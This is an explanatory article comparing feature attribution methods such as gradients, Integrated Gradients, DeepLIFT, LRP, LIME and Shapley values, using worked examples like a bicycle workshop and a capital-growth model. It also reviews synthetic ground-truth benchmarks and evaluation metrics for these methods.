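# How feature attribution methods differ on linear and nonlinear, local and global model behaviour

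## What feature attribution methods compute

Feature attribution methods explain the outputs of machine learning models. A method takes a trained model and one input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table, and gives each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column) a score for how much it mattered to the model's output. Developers use these scores to find faults in their models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also computed them for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, so that a retina specialist could check which parts of an image contributed to a grade.

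Two standard attribution methods can rank different features first for the same model and input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradient method scores each investment by its slope, 1.05 against 10, so the second ranks first. Input×Gradient multiplies each slope by the amount invested, giving 105,000 against 10,000, so the first investment ranks higher. Both calculations are correct, but they serve different purposes. The slopes help an investor decide where to put the next dollar, while the products show how much of the 115,000 dollars came from each investment.

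### Sensitivity, contribution and the baseline

A model $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and outputs a single number, $f(x)$. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is usually the score of one class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define a feature attribution method as any rule that turns a model and an input into $d$ numbers, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_d$. This definition does not specify what the numbers measure.

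Feature attribution methods mostly measure either sensitivity or contributions. Sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly at the given input, which is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$. A contribution is the share of a difference in output that a method credits to a feature. Computing that difference requires a second input, the baseline $x'$, which represents the absence of the features. Common baselines are a black image, a vector of zeros and the average of the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the model's score is close to zero.

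Contributions are complete when they add up to the whole difference:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Other authors call the same property summation-to-delta, efficiency or local accuracy. It fixes the total and leaves the split open.

The choice of baseline can change a feature's score substantially. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, use a test problem that includes a feature with a mean of 2, which adds one unit to the output for each unit of its value. With the same model and data, this feature's average contribution is 2 against a baseline of zero and 0 against a baseline equal to its mean.

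### Linear, additive and interacting functions

How far the methods part depends on the shape of $f$. A linear function is a weighted sum,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

with a constant $b$ and one weight $w_i$ per feature. Its slopes are the same everywhere, and the contribution of feature $i$ is simply $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, which is why all the contribution methods below coincide on linear models once they share a baseline. With a zero baseline this is weight times value, the quantity from which *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* starts when it extends the transparency of linear models to networks.

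An additive function sums a separate function of each feature and a constant, $f(x) = b + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$. Koenen and Wright's test problem, $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, is additive but not linear. The slope for $X_3$ depends only on the value of $X_3$.

Features interact when no such sum can reproduce the function, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the value of another. The product $x_1 x_2$ is a simple example. Sundararajan and colleagues use $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. This function gives the number of bicycles a workshop can build from $x_1$ frames and $x_2$ pairs of wheels. With one frame and three pairs of wheels it can build one bicycle, and the question is how much of that bicycle to credit to the frame.

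Taimeskhanov and Garreau measure how far a smooth model is from linear by $M$, the maximum size of its matrix of second derivatives over inputs between 0 and 1. For a linear function, $M$ is zero. They consider attribution methods that are complete, give irrelevant features a score of zero, score a weighted sum of models with the same weighted sum of the models' scores, and change only moderately when the model changes slightly. Any such method must return the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder of at most $L d M/2$, where $d$ is the number of input features and $L$ bounds the method's response to changes in the model. For fixed $L$ and $d$, a smaller $M$ therefore limits how much these methods can disagree. The bound does not apply directly to the many networks made of linear pieces joined at kinks, because they have no second derivative at a kink. Taimeskhanov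 and Garreau extend the argument to these networks by smoothing them first.

### Methods that use gradients

The gradient method scores a feature by its sensitivity:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network compute all $d$ derivatives. Saliency maps, a common way to display these derivatives for images, show their absolute values, so they don't distinguish pixels that raise the output from pixels that lower it. In the workshop, the scores are 1 for frames and 0 for wheels, because another frame would allow one more bicycle to be built but another pair of wheels would not.

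Input×Gradient multiplies that slope by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The formula has an implicit baseline of zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. In effect, it extends the slope at $x$ in a straight line back to the origin, so it is inaccurate when the function curves in between. For the term $X_3^2$ above, the contribution measured from zero is $x_3^2$, but slope times value gives $2x_3 \cdot x_3$, which is twice as much.

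Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the single slope with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ marks the position on the line, 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. A computer approximates the integral in $m$ steps by averaging the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line and multiplying each feature's average by $x_i - x_i'$. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. The scores from the exact integral sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so a user can compare the sum of the approximate scores with this difference and add steps if the two do not match.

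Their motivating example is a function of one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the rectified linear unit that many networks use as their nonlinearity. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient and Input×Gradient are both zero, even though the feature has raised the output. The average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full rise of 1.

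DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, seeks contributions with a single backward pass. Take a network in which neuron $j$ forms a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} a_i + b_j$ of the activations $a_i$ in the layer below and sends it through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The algorithm runs the baseline through the network and records the value $z_j'$ at every neuron, then runs the actual input and records $z_j$. Next it gives each step a multiplier, which plays the part of a slope measured over the whole distance between the two runs. Across a weighted sum the multiplier is the weight $w_{ji}$. Across a nonlinearity, the standard "Rescale" rule sets it to

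$$\frac{\sigma(z_j) - \sigma(z_j')}{z_j - z_j'}$$

and falls back on the ordinary derivative when the denominator comes close to zero. Multipliers combine as derivatives do, by multiplication along each route through the network and addition over the routes. If $m_i$ is the resulting multiplier from feature $i$ to the output, the score is $\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\, m_i$. Shrikumar and colleagues noticed that the Rescale rule gives all the credit for a minimum to the smaller input, and they proposed an alternative, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative changes separately.

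Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also works backwards, but what it passes down is a quantity named relevance. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to its own output. Each neuron $j$ then hands its relevance $r_j$ to the neurons below in proportion to what each of them fed into it:

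$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji} a_i}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, r_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. The attribution is the relevance that reaches the input layer. *What is relevant in a text document?* interprets positive values as evidence for the class and negative values as evidence against it. The method is based on the principle that total relevance is the same in every layer. The $\epsilon$-rule does not fully preserve this total, because the bias $b_j$ and $\epsilon$ in the denominator absorb some of the relevance.

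Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT and LRP are both the ordinary backward pass with one substitution. DeepLIFT replaces the true slope $\sigma'(z)$ at each nonlinearity with the ratio of differences above, and LRP replaces it with $\sigma(z)/z$. Each method then multiplies the result by the input, or for DeepLIFT by the input's difference from the baseline, to get the score. For a ReLU, $\sigma(z)/z$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, just like the true slope, so LRP reduces to Input×Gradient on networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. For a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that equals one half at zero, LRP's ratio is a poor substitute for the true slope when $z$ is near 0. At $z = 0.01$ the true slope is 0.25 and the ratio is about 50.

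### Methods that use altered inputs

In a second family of methods, the analyst changes the input, runs the model again and looks at the output. These methods need no access to the model's internals.

Occlusion, or feature ablation, does this one feature at a time:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{i \to x_i'})$$

where $x_{i \to x_i'}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to its baseline value and everything else left alone. It takes one extra run of the model per feature. For images, analysts often cover a patch of pixels at once, and the size of the patch changes the map considerably: in an example that Ancona and colleagues show, only the larger patches pick out the main subject. In the workshop, taking away the frame costs one bicycle and taking away the wheels also costs one bicycle. The scores are 1 and 1, which add up to 2 when the workshop has only one bicycle to explain.

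LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, alters many features at once and summarises the results with a surrogate model, a simple function that approximates $f$ on altered copies of one input. A mask $z$ is a list of ones and zeros, where $z_i = 1$ keeps feature $i$ and $z_i = 0$ removes it. The procedure draws many masks, builds the altered input $x_z$ for each, runs the model on all of them, gives each copy a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that is larger the closer the copy is to the original, and fits the line

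$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

by minimising $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated surrogates, so that most coefficients come out at zero. The remaining $\phi_i$ are the scores.

The choice of weights can change the slopes substantially. The workshop has four possible copies (both parts, frame only, wheels only, neither), with outputs 1, 0, 0 and 0. With equal weights and no penalty, the best line has slopes of ½ and ½ and an intercept of −¼, so it predicts ¾ for the actual input, whose output is 1. If the analyst gives the empty copy no weight, the line fits the other three exactly and both slopes become 1, the same as the occlusion scores. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a related concern that the altered copies may all lie in a region where the output is flat.

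Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on them the framework SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Let $S$ be a set of features that are present, $|S|$ the number of features in it, and $v(S)$ the model's output when those features have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The exact Shapley value is

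$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over all sets that leave out feature $i$. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ if all $d$ features arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change a feature makes on arrival. In the workshop, whichever part arrives second completes the bicycle and takes the credit, and the average over the two possible orders is ½ each.

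Computing the sum exactly takes $2^d$ values of $v$, which is over a million for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat 20 features as roughly the practical limit and describe two ways to estimate the sum for more features. One is to sample orders. The algorithm draws a random order, starts at the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one by one, and records each change in output. It then averages each feature's changes over $M$ such orders. The average is unbiased, and its variance is proportional to $1/M$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

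The other estimator, KernelSHAP, is a regression. It fits the same line $g(z)$ as LIME, without a penalty, and weights each mask by

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d - |z|)}$$

where $|z|$ counts the features that the mask keeps and $\binom{d}{|z|}$ counts the masks that keep that many. Masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing get the most weight: with ten features, a mask that keeps one of them weighs 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. For the full mask and the empty mask the weight is infinite, so the algorithm forces the line through those two points, and completeness follows. With all $2^d$ masks, the coefficients equal the exact Shapley values. In practice the algorithm samples a much smaller number. An earlier paper by Lundberg and Lee, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), had already described the LIME examples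 as approximations of Shapley-type values under a different weighting.

The table groups the methods by what they are meant to compute and how they compute it, and includes the workshop scores for comparison. The baseline is zero, and the DeepLIFT and LRP scores are for a network that computes the minimum as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$.

| Method | Aims at | Means | Complete? | Frame, wheels |
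|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | sensitivity | gradient at the input | no | 1, 0 |
| Input×Gradient | contribution from zero | gradient at the input | on linear functions, not in general | 1, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | contribution | gradients along a line | yes | 1, 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | contribution | modified backward pass | yes, unless the network multiplies activations | 1, 0 |
| LRP ($\epsilon$-rule) | contribution from zero | modified backward pass | if there are no biases and σ(0) = 0 | 1, 0 |
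| Occlusion | contribution, one feature at a time | altered inputs | on additive functions, not in general | 1, 1 |
| LIME | slope of a surrogate | altered inputs | not in general | ½, ½ with equal weights |
| Exact Shapley values | contribution, averaged over orders | altered inputs | yes | ½, ½ |
| Sampled orders, KernelSHAP | the Shapley values | altered inputs | yes | ½, ½ on average |

### Different targets and estimation error

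Two methods can give conflicting scores because they estimate different quantities, or because they estimate the same quantity and at least one does so badly. More computation reduces estimation error, but if the methods estimate different quantities, it only makes each estimate more precise.

Sensitivity and contribution are different quantities, as the investment example shows. Changing the baseline also changes the quantity being computed. Sarpong and Commey work through $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes ½ to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it attributes 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

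Two methods can compute different quantities even when they share a baseline. In the workshop, Integrated Gradients gives the frame all the credit and the Shapley value gives it half. Both methods add up slopes along a route from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line, along which frames are always the scarcer part. The Shapley value averages over all the routes that move one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but they conceded that averages over several paths can do so too. They wrote that choosing between the two answers for the minimum "seems somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other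 researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They offer four new sets of conditions that single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods, though these justify the method only to users who accept the conditions.

On an additive function, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values with the same baseline $x'$ all give feature $i$ the attribution $h_i(x_i) - h_i(x_i')$, because changing that feature has the same effect whatever the values of the other features. If the three methods disagree despite sharing a baseline and being computed accurately, the model must contain an interaction between features.

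Shapley values are also ambiguous because $v(S)$ can be defined in several ways. An analyst can fix absent features at one baseline, average the model's output over many rows of data, or average only over values that plausibly occur with the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages agree when the features are independent but generally differ otherwise. Two programs that report "Shapley values" may therefore be estimating different quantities.

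Estimation error depends on the number of steps in Integrated Gradients and on the number of sampled orders or masks for Shapley values. Completeness is a useful check for Integrated Gradients, because using too few steps usually makes the total visibly wrong. It can't detect sampling error in Shapley values, because the changes along any single order always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the workshop example, a single order gives scores of 0 and 1, which have the correct total even though the exact values are ½ and ½. KernelSHAP imposes the total as a constraint, so its total is also correct however few masks it samples. A better test for sampled Shapley values is to rerun the estimator with new random draws and see how much the scores change.

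DeepLIFT does not fit neatly into this division, because Ancona and colleagues treat it as a fast approximation of Integrated Gradients, while Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as a fast approximation of Shapley values. These targets differ, so the same DeepLIFT score can be exact by one standard and wrong by the other, as it is in the workshop. Sundararajan and colleagues also constructed two networks that compute the same function, yet DeepLIFT gives them different scores, as does LRP. Such scores therefore depend partly on how the network is wired, and no quantity that depends on the function alone can be their exact target.

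### Two meanings of local and global

The words "local" and "global" have two unrelated meanings in this literature. Ancona and colleagues call an attribution local if it describes the effect of infinitesimal changes to the input, and global if it describes the effect of a feature relative to a baseline. By this definition, the gradient is local, and Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion are global. Local attributions help someone who wants to know how to change an input to get a different output, such as an attacker looking for a tiny change that fools a classifier.

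Far more often, "local" means that the scores explain one prediction, and "global" means that they summarise the model over many inputs. Sarpong and Commey use "local" this way in their title, and in this sense Integrated Gradients is a local method. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) calls methods that need a reference point "semi-local", because the user can change what the scores explain by choosing a different reference point.

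The two distinctions are independent. A gradient at one input concerns small changes and one prediction, while the average size of the gradient over a dataset concerns small changes and the whole model. Shapley values for one loan applicant measure distance from a baseline for one prediction, and the average of their absolute values over all applicants does so for the whole model. Koenen and Wright explain why scores for one prediction cannot replace a summary of the model. In a linear model, a feature with a large weight contributes almost nothing to a prediction when its value is near the baseline, however much the model relies on it for other inputs.

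## What counts as a correct attribution

Testing an attribution method requires correct scores to compare its scores with, and natural datasets don't provide them. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) illustrates this with a network that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre's X-rays show cancer much more often, and each has a small timestamp in the corner. The network could achieve high accuracy by relying on the timestamp, the tissue or both. Developers use attribution methods because they don't know which of these the network relies on, so they can't check whether the scores are correct.

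Doctors could mark the tumours by hand, but their marks would show what a doctor looks at. If an attribution map highlights the timestamp instead, the map may be wrong, or the network may be using the timestamp. Covering parts of a real X-ray and watching the output doesn't settle the question either, because the covered image looks unlike anything in the training data, which alone may change the output.

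Researchers get around this by designing the data, the model or both for the test. They can then take the ground truth, the attribution that the test treats as correct, from the process that generated the data, the known weights of a handcrafted model, or the measured effect of changing a trained model's input.

### Ground truth from data, weights and interventions

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) takes its ground truth from the data. In its linear dataset, only five of the 20 features determine the class, apart from some random noise. The correct score for each of these five is the size of its true weight times its distance from the training mean, divided by the total for all five. The correct scores don't depend on the weights of the tested network, which reached 92.1 per cent accuracy.

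A researcher who handcrafts a model sets every weight and so knows which features can affect the output. Intervening on a trained model requires less control over the model. The researcher changes one feature, runs the model again and takes the change in output as that feature's true importance. The altered input must still resemble the training data, which is easier to guarantee when the researcher also generates that data.

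These standards can conflict on a single prediction. Suppose ice cream sales depend only on the outdoor temperature $x_1$, and the data also include readings $x_2$ and $x_3$ from two thermometers that follow $x_1$ closely. A handcrafted model outputs $\max(x_2, x_3)$, which tracks sales well. When $x_1 = 24$, $x_2 = 25$ and $x_3 = 23$, it outputs 25.

- By the data process, only $x_1$ matters.
- By the model's formula, $x_2$ and $x_3$ matter, and they have equal roles.
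- By intervention, only $x_2$ matters on this day. Lowering it by one degree lowers the output to 24, while lowering $x_1$ or $x_3$ by one degree changes nothing.

The appropriate standard depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues this for two versions of the Shapley value, using credit risk and biological discovery as examples. An applicant who asks why a model refused a loan needs to know which features the model used. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares about the genes and uses the model only to find them. *EXACT* (2024) gives priority to the data in general, on the grounds that nobody can understand a model of many variables without knowing the distribution of its training data.

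Faithfulness, however, concerns the model. Ground truth from the data process can measure it only if the model has learned that process.

### Networks that ignore the intended features

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, showed that a network can classify its training data perfectly without using everything its designers intended it to use. They drew one image for each of two classes and trained a network on them. The first image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the second had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. The researchers then split each image to test the central and edge objects separately. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent on the edge objects but fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, on the central ones, because the network had ignored the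 centre.

Two training images prove that this can happen but are little evidence of how often it does. Still, the result weakens the common assumption that an accurate network uses the whole object. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, treats the whole of a geometric shape as the correct attribution because its networks recognise such shapes on busy backgrounds with around 99 per cent accuracy. That accuracy is good evidence that the networks use the shapes rather than the backgrounds, but it doesn't show whether they use a whole square or just its corners.

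Zhou and colleagues had found the same problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds. Its designers matched the background perfectly to the label and expected attributions to fall on the background. But a network trained on those images was accurate when given either the background or the animal alone, so this expectation had no firm basis.

They addressed this by making every other feature useless. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the species no longer predicted the label. Then they altered every image in the positive class in one of five ways: adding a watermark, blurring, changing the brightness, shifting the hue or adding pixel noise. A network that does much better than 50 per cent on new images must be using the alteration. The correct region includes the places where an alteration could have appeared, because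 a network can also learn from its absence.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, of which 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these 70, they expected nearly all the attribution to fall inside the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution inside regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would place 40 per cent there. The methods generally detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether attention weights, which some text models use internally to combine words, work as attributions. In beer reviews where only the articles "a" and "the" predicted the label, articles received 8.6 per cent of the attention in the first model, little more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words.

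These tests are stricter on some methods than on others. High accuracy limits how often irrelevant pixels change the network's decision, but these pixels may still change its score slightly. A gradient map that highlights them may accurately show the score's sensitivity to them.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about training by setting the weights themselves, as *XAI-Units* (2025) later did for a wider range of model behaviours. Their main network, which has 17 layers in one version, recognises a fixed set of colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common. Every pixel in a coloured patch counts for the target class if it has that class's colour and against it otherwise, and all pixels of the same colour have an equal effect.

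A method passes the test if its F1 score is at least 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the attribution that lands on relevant pixels, and recall, how fully the attribution covers them. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey (RGB 20, 20, 20), and failed when it was black. LIME failed with one image segmentation algorithm and passed with two others. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong.

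With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients can give background pixels part of the credit. It can therefore be accurate for that baseline and still fail a test that counts only the coloured patches as correct.

### Measuring the distance from the ground truth

Once a test has correct scores $g_1, \dots, g_d$, it needs a rule for comparing a method's scores with them. The mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\phi_i - g_i)^2,$$

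where lower is better. It makes sense only when both lists use the same units and baseline, because a method that doubles every correct score has a large error even though its ranking is perfect.

Rank correlation ignores the units. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and computes the correlation between the two lists of ranks: 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Top-$k$ precision looks only at the highest scores, and is the fraction of a method's $k$ top features that belong among the truly important ones. A further metric uses the set $N$ of features known to be irrelevant and gives the share of attribution that falls on them:

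$$\frac{\sum_{i \in N}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\phi_i|}$$

SHAP's 69 per cent inside the altered region therefore corresponds to 31 per cent on irrelevant pixels.

The metrics can favour different methods. In the following made-up case the correct scores are 4, 2, 0 and 0.

| Metric | Method A: 2, 1, 0, 0 | Method B: 3, 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 1.25 | 0.94 |
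| Spearman rank correlation | 1 | 0.78 |
| Precision of the top feature | 1 | 0 |
| Share on irrelevant features (lower is better) | 0% | 13% |

Method B is closer to the correct numbers on average, yet it puts the wrong feature first and credits two features that do nothing.

The same thing happens with real methods. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on additive, nonlinear data with correlated features, then explained it with different attribution methods. BreakDown had the worst correlation with exact Shapley values (−0.127) but the best score for monotonicity, a metric that checks whether the model's output changes by increasing amounts as features are added in order of their scores. BreakDown suits that metric because it builds its scores by greedily picking features according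 to their effect on the output.

For natural data, where $g$ is missing, a popular substitute is to remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) identified a serious flaw in this test, which is that accuracy can also fall because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value reduced accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but a new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original fall therefore came from unfamiliarity rather than lost information.

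Hooker and colleagues propose an alternative called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. A sharper fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. With a reversed ranking, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative features had been removed, as it should. On three collections of photographs, the gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking, while two methods that combine many noisy copies of the gradient did much better.

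ROAR has its own weakness, because the retrained network is a different model from the original. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the original relied on $x_1$ and the retrained network does equally well with $x_2$, removing $x_1$ does not lower accuracy, so a correct attribution gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and recommend measuring at several levels of removal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias linked to the blurriness of attribution maps. ROAR mainly measures how much information about the label the chosen pixels contain, so a poor ROAR score is weaker evidence about faithfulness than an error measured against a known model.

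Evaluating attributions without retraining is no more reliable. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by their handcrafted ground truth and again by "insertion", which restores pixels in order of attribution and measures the output. The rank correlation between the two was 0.42. When they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may, the correlation fell to 0.02.

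### The 2026 intervention benchmark

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, compared the attributions from nine methods with the measured effects of interventions on trained models. They started from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth that lets researchers remove a beak or a wing cleanly. Its training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not create a kind of input absent from training. The importance of a part is the model's output for the whole bird minus its output for the bird without that part.

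For the image test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes in 47 classes and trained an image network that classified them with an F1 score of 0.89. For the time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from a central point, which gave sequences of up to 1,251 steps. The classifier reached only 0.63 on these sequences. The attribution test is still valid, because the ground truth is what the model does, including its mistakes.

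The tabular data had three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label was positive when

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

A network with three layers of 128 neurons learned this rule from about four million rows and reached an F1 score of 0.98. The intervention lowered one feature by a single step of 0.01.

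The main metric, SIM, compares two lists of importance scores that each sum to 1. It adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature, so identical lists score 1. For images and time series, the researchers also used area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a method separates relevant from irrelevant places. A random map scores 0.5. Their third metric, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures mismatch and is 0 for identical lists.

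| Method | Tabular SIM | Time series SIM | Image SIM | Image AUC | Image KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | – | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| LORE | 0.784 | – | – | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | – | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | – | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 0.007 | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 0.442 | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |
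| RISE | – | 0.522 | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – | – | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – | – | – |

LORE fits simple decision rules to generated neighbours of the input. RISE hides random parts of the input and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's output on the masked input. T-SHAP estimates Shapley values for stretches of a time series.

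The gradient's near-perfect tabular score follows largely from the design. For a small step, the change in output is close to the slope times the step:

$$f(x) - f(x_{i \to x_i - 0.01}) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor 0.01 is the same for every feature and disappears when the scores are scaled to sum to 1, so the ground truth is almost the gradient. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME used zero as the baseline or replacement value, so they measured the effect of a much larger change.

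In the label rule's weighted sum, a feature's contribution measured from zero can differ greatly from the effect of changing it by one step. At $x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.5)$, the sum is about 0.66 and the label is positive. Measured from zero, the first feature contributes 75 per cent of the sum, the second 12 and the third 13. But the sine curve has nearly flattened at 0.9, so lowering the first feature by one step has little effect, and the one-step effects divide 20, 58 and 22 per cent. A method that computed the contributions from zero perfectly would have a SIM of 0.45 against a ground truth based on one-step effects.

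The tabular result is thus good evidence that the gradient measures sensitivity, but it is only weak evidence that the other methods measure contributions badly. KernelSHAP's low score is unlikely to come from too few samples, since three features allow only eight masks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose a small step because it needs no baseline and keeps the altered row among the values in the training data. That choice also determines which quantity a method must measure to score well. *AGOP-IxG* makes a similar choice in its nonlinear datasets, where it computes the correct scores by applying Input×Gradient to the true function.

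On time series, the intervention removes a whole part of the bird and changes a stretch of the sequence. RISE also hides stretches, which may help explain its lead. KernelSHAP treated every time step as a separate feature, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it therefore missed the dependence between neighbouring steps. They add that a small background set, made of class averages to save computation, may also have hurt its performance. The score of 0.007 applies to that configuration, not to Shapley values for time series in general.

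The ranking of methods on images depends on the metric. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients tie for first place on SIM, where LIME is last, but LIME leads on AUC and KL. LIME and KernelSHAP used segments that separate the bird from the background, which raises their AUC, but they divided the credit poorly among the parts. Scores also varied greatly between images. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation of SIM was 0.430, larger than the mean score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues interpret the changes in ranking as support for a "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single method is best for every task.

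### Whether synthetic tests predict real performance

A method that passes tests on silhouettes or generated tables may still fail on a hospital's neural network. Sithakoul (2024), in *BEExAI*, warned that synthetic data may not represent real-world scenarios accurately, and developers of such tests largely agree. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe their test as a complement to evaluation in real applications. Liu and colleagues write that there is "almost certainly a gap" between synthetic and real data, and see a trade-off between realism and knowing the right answer.

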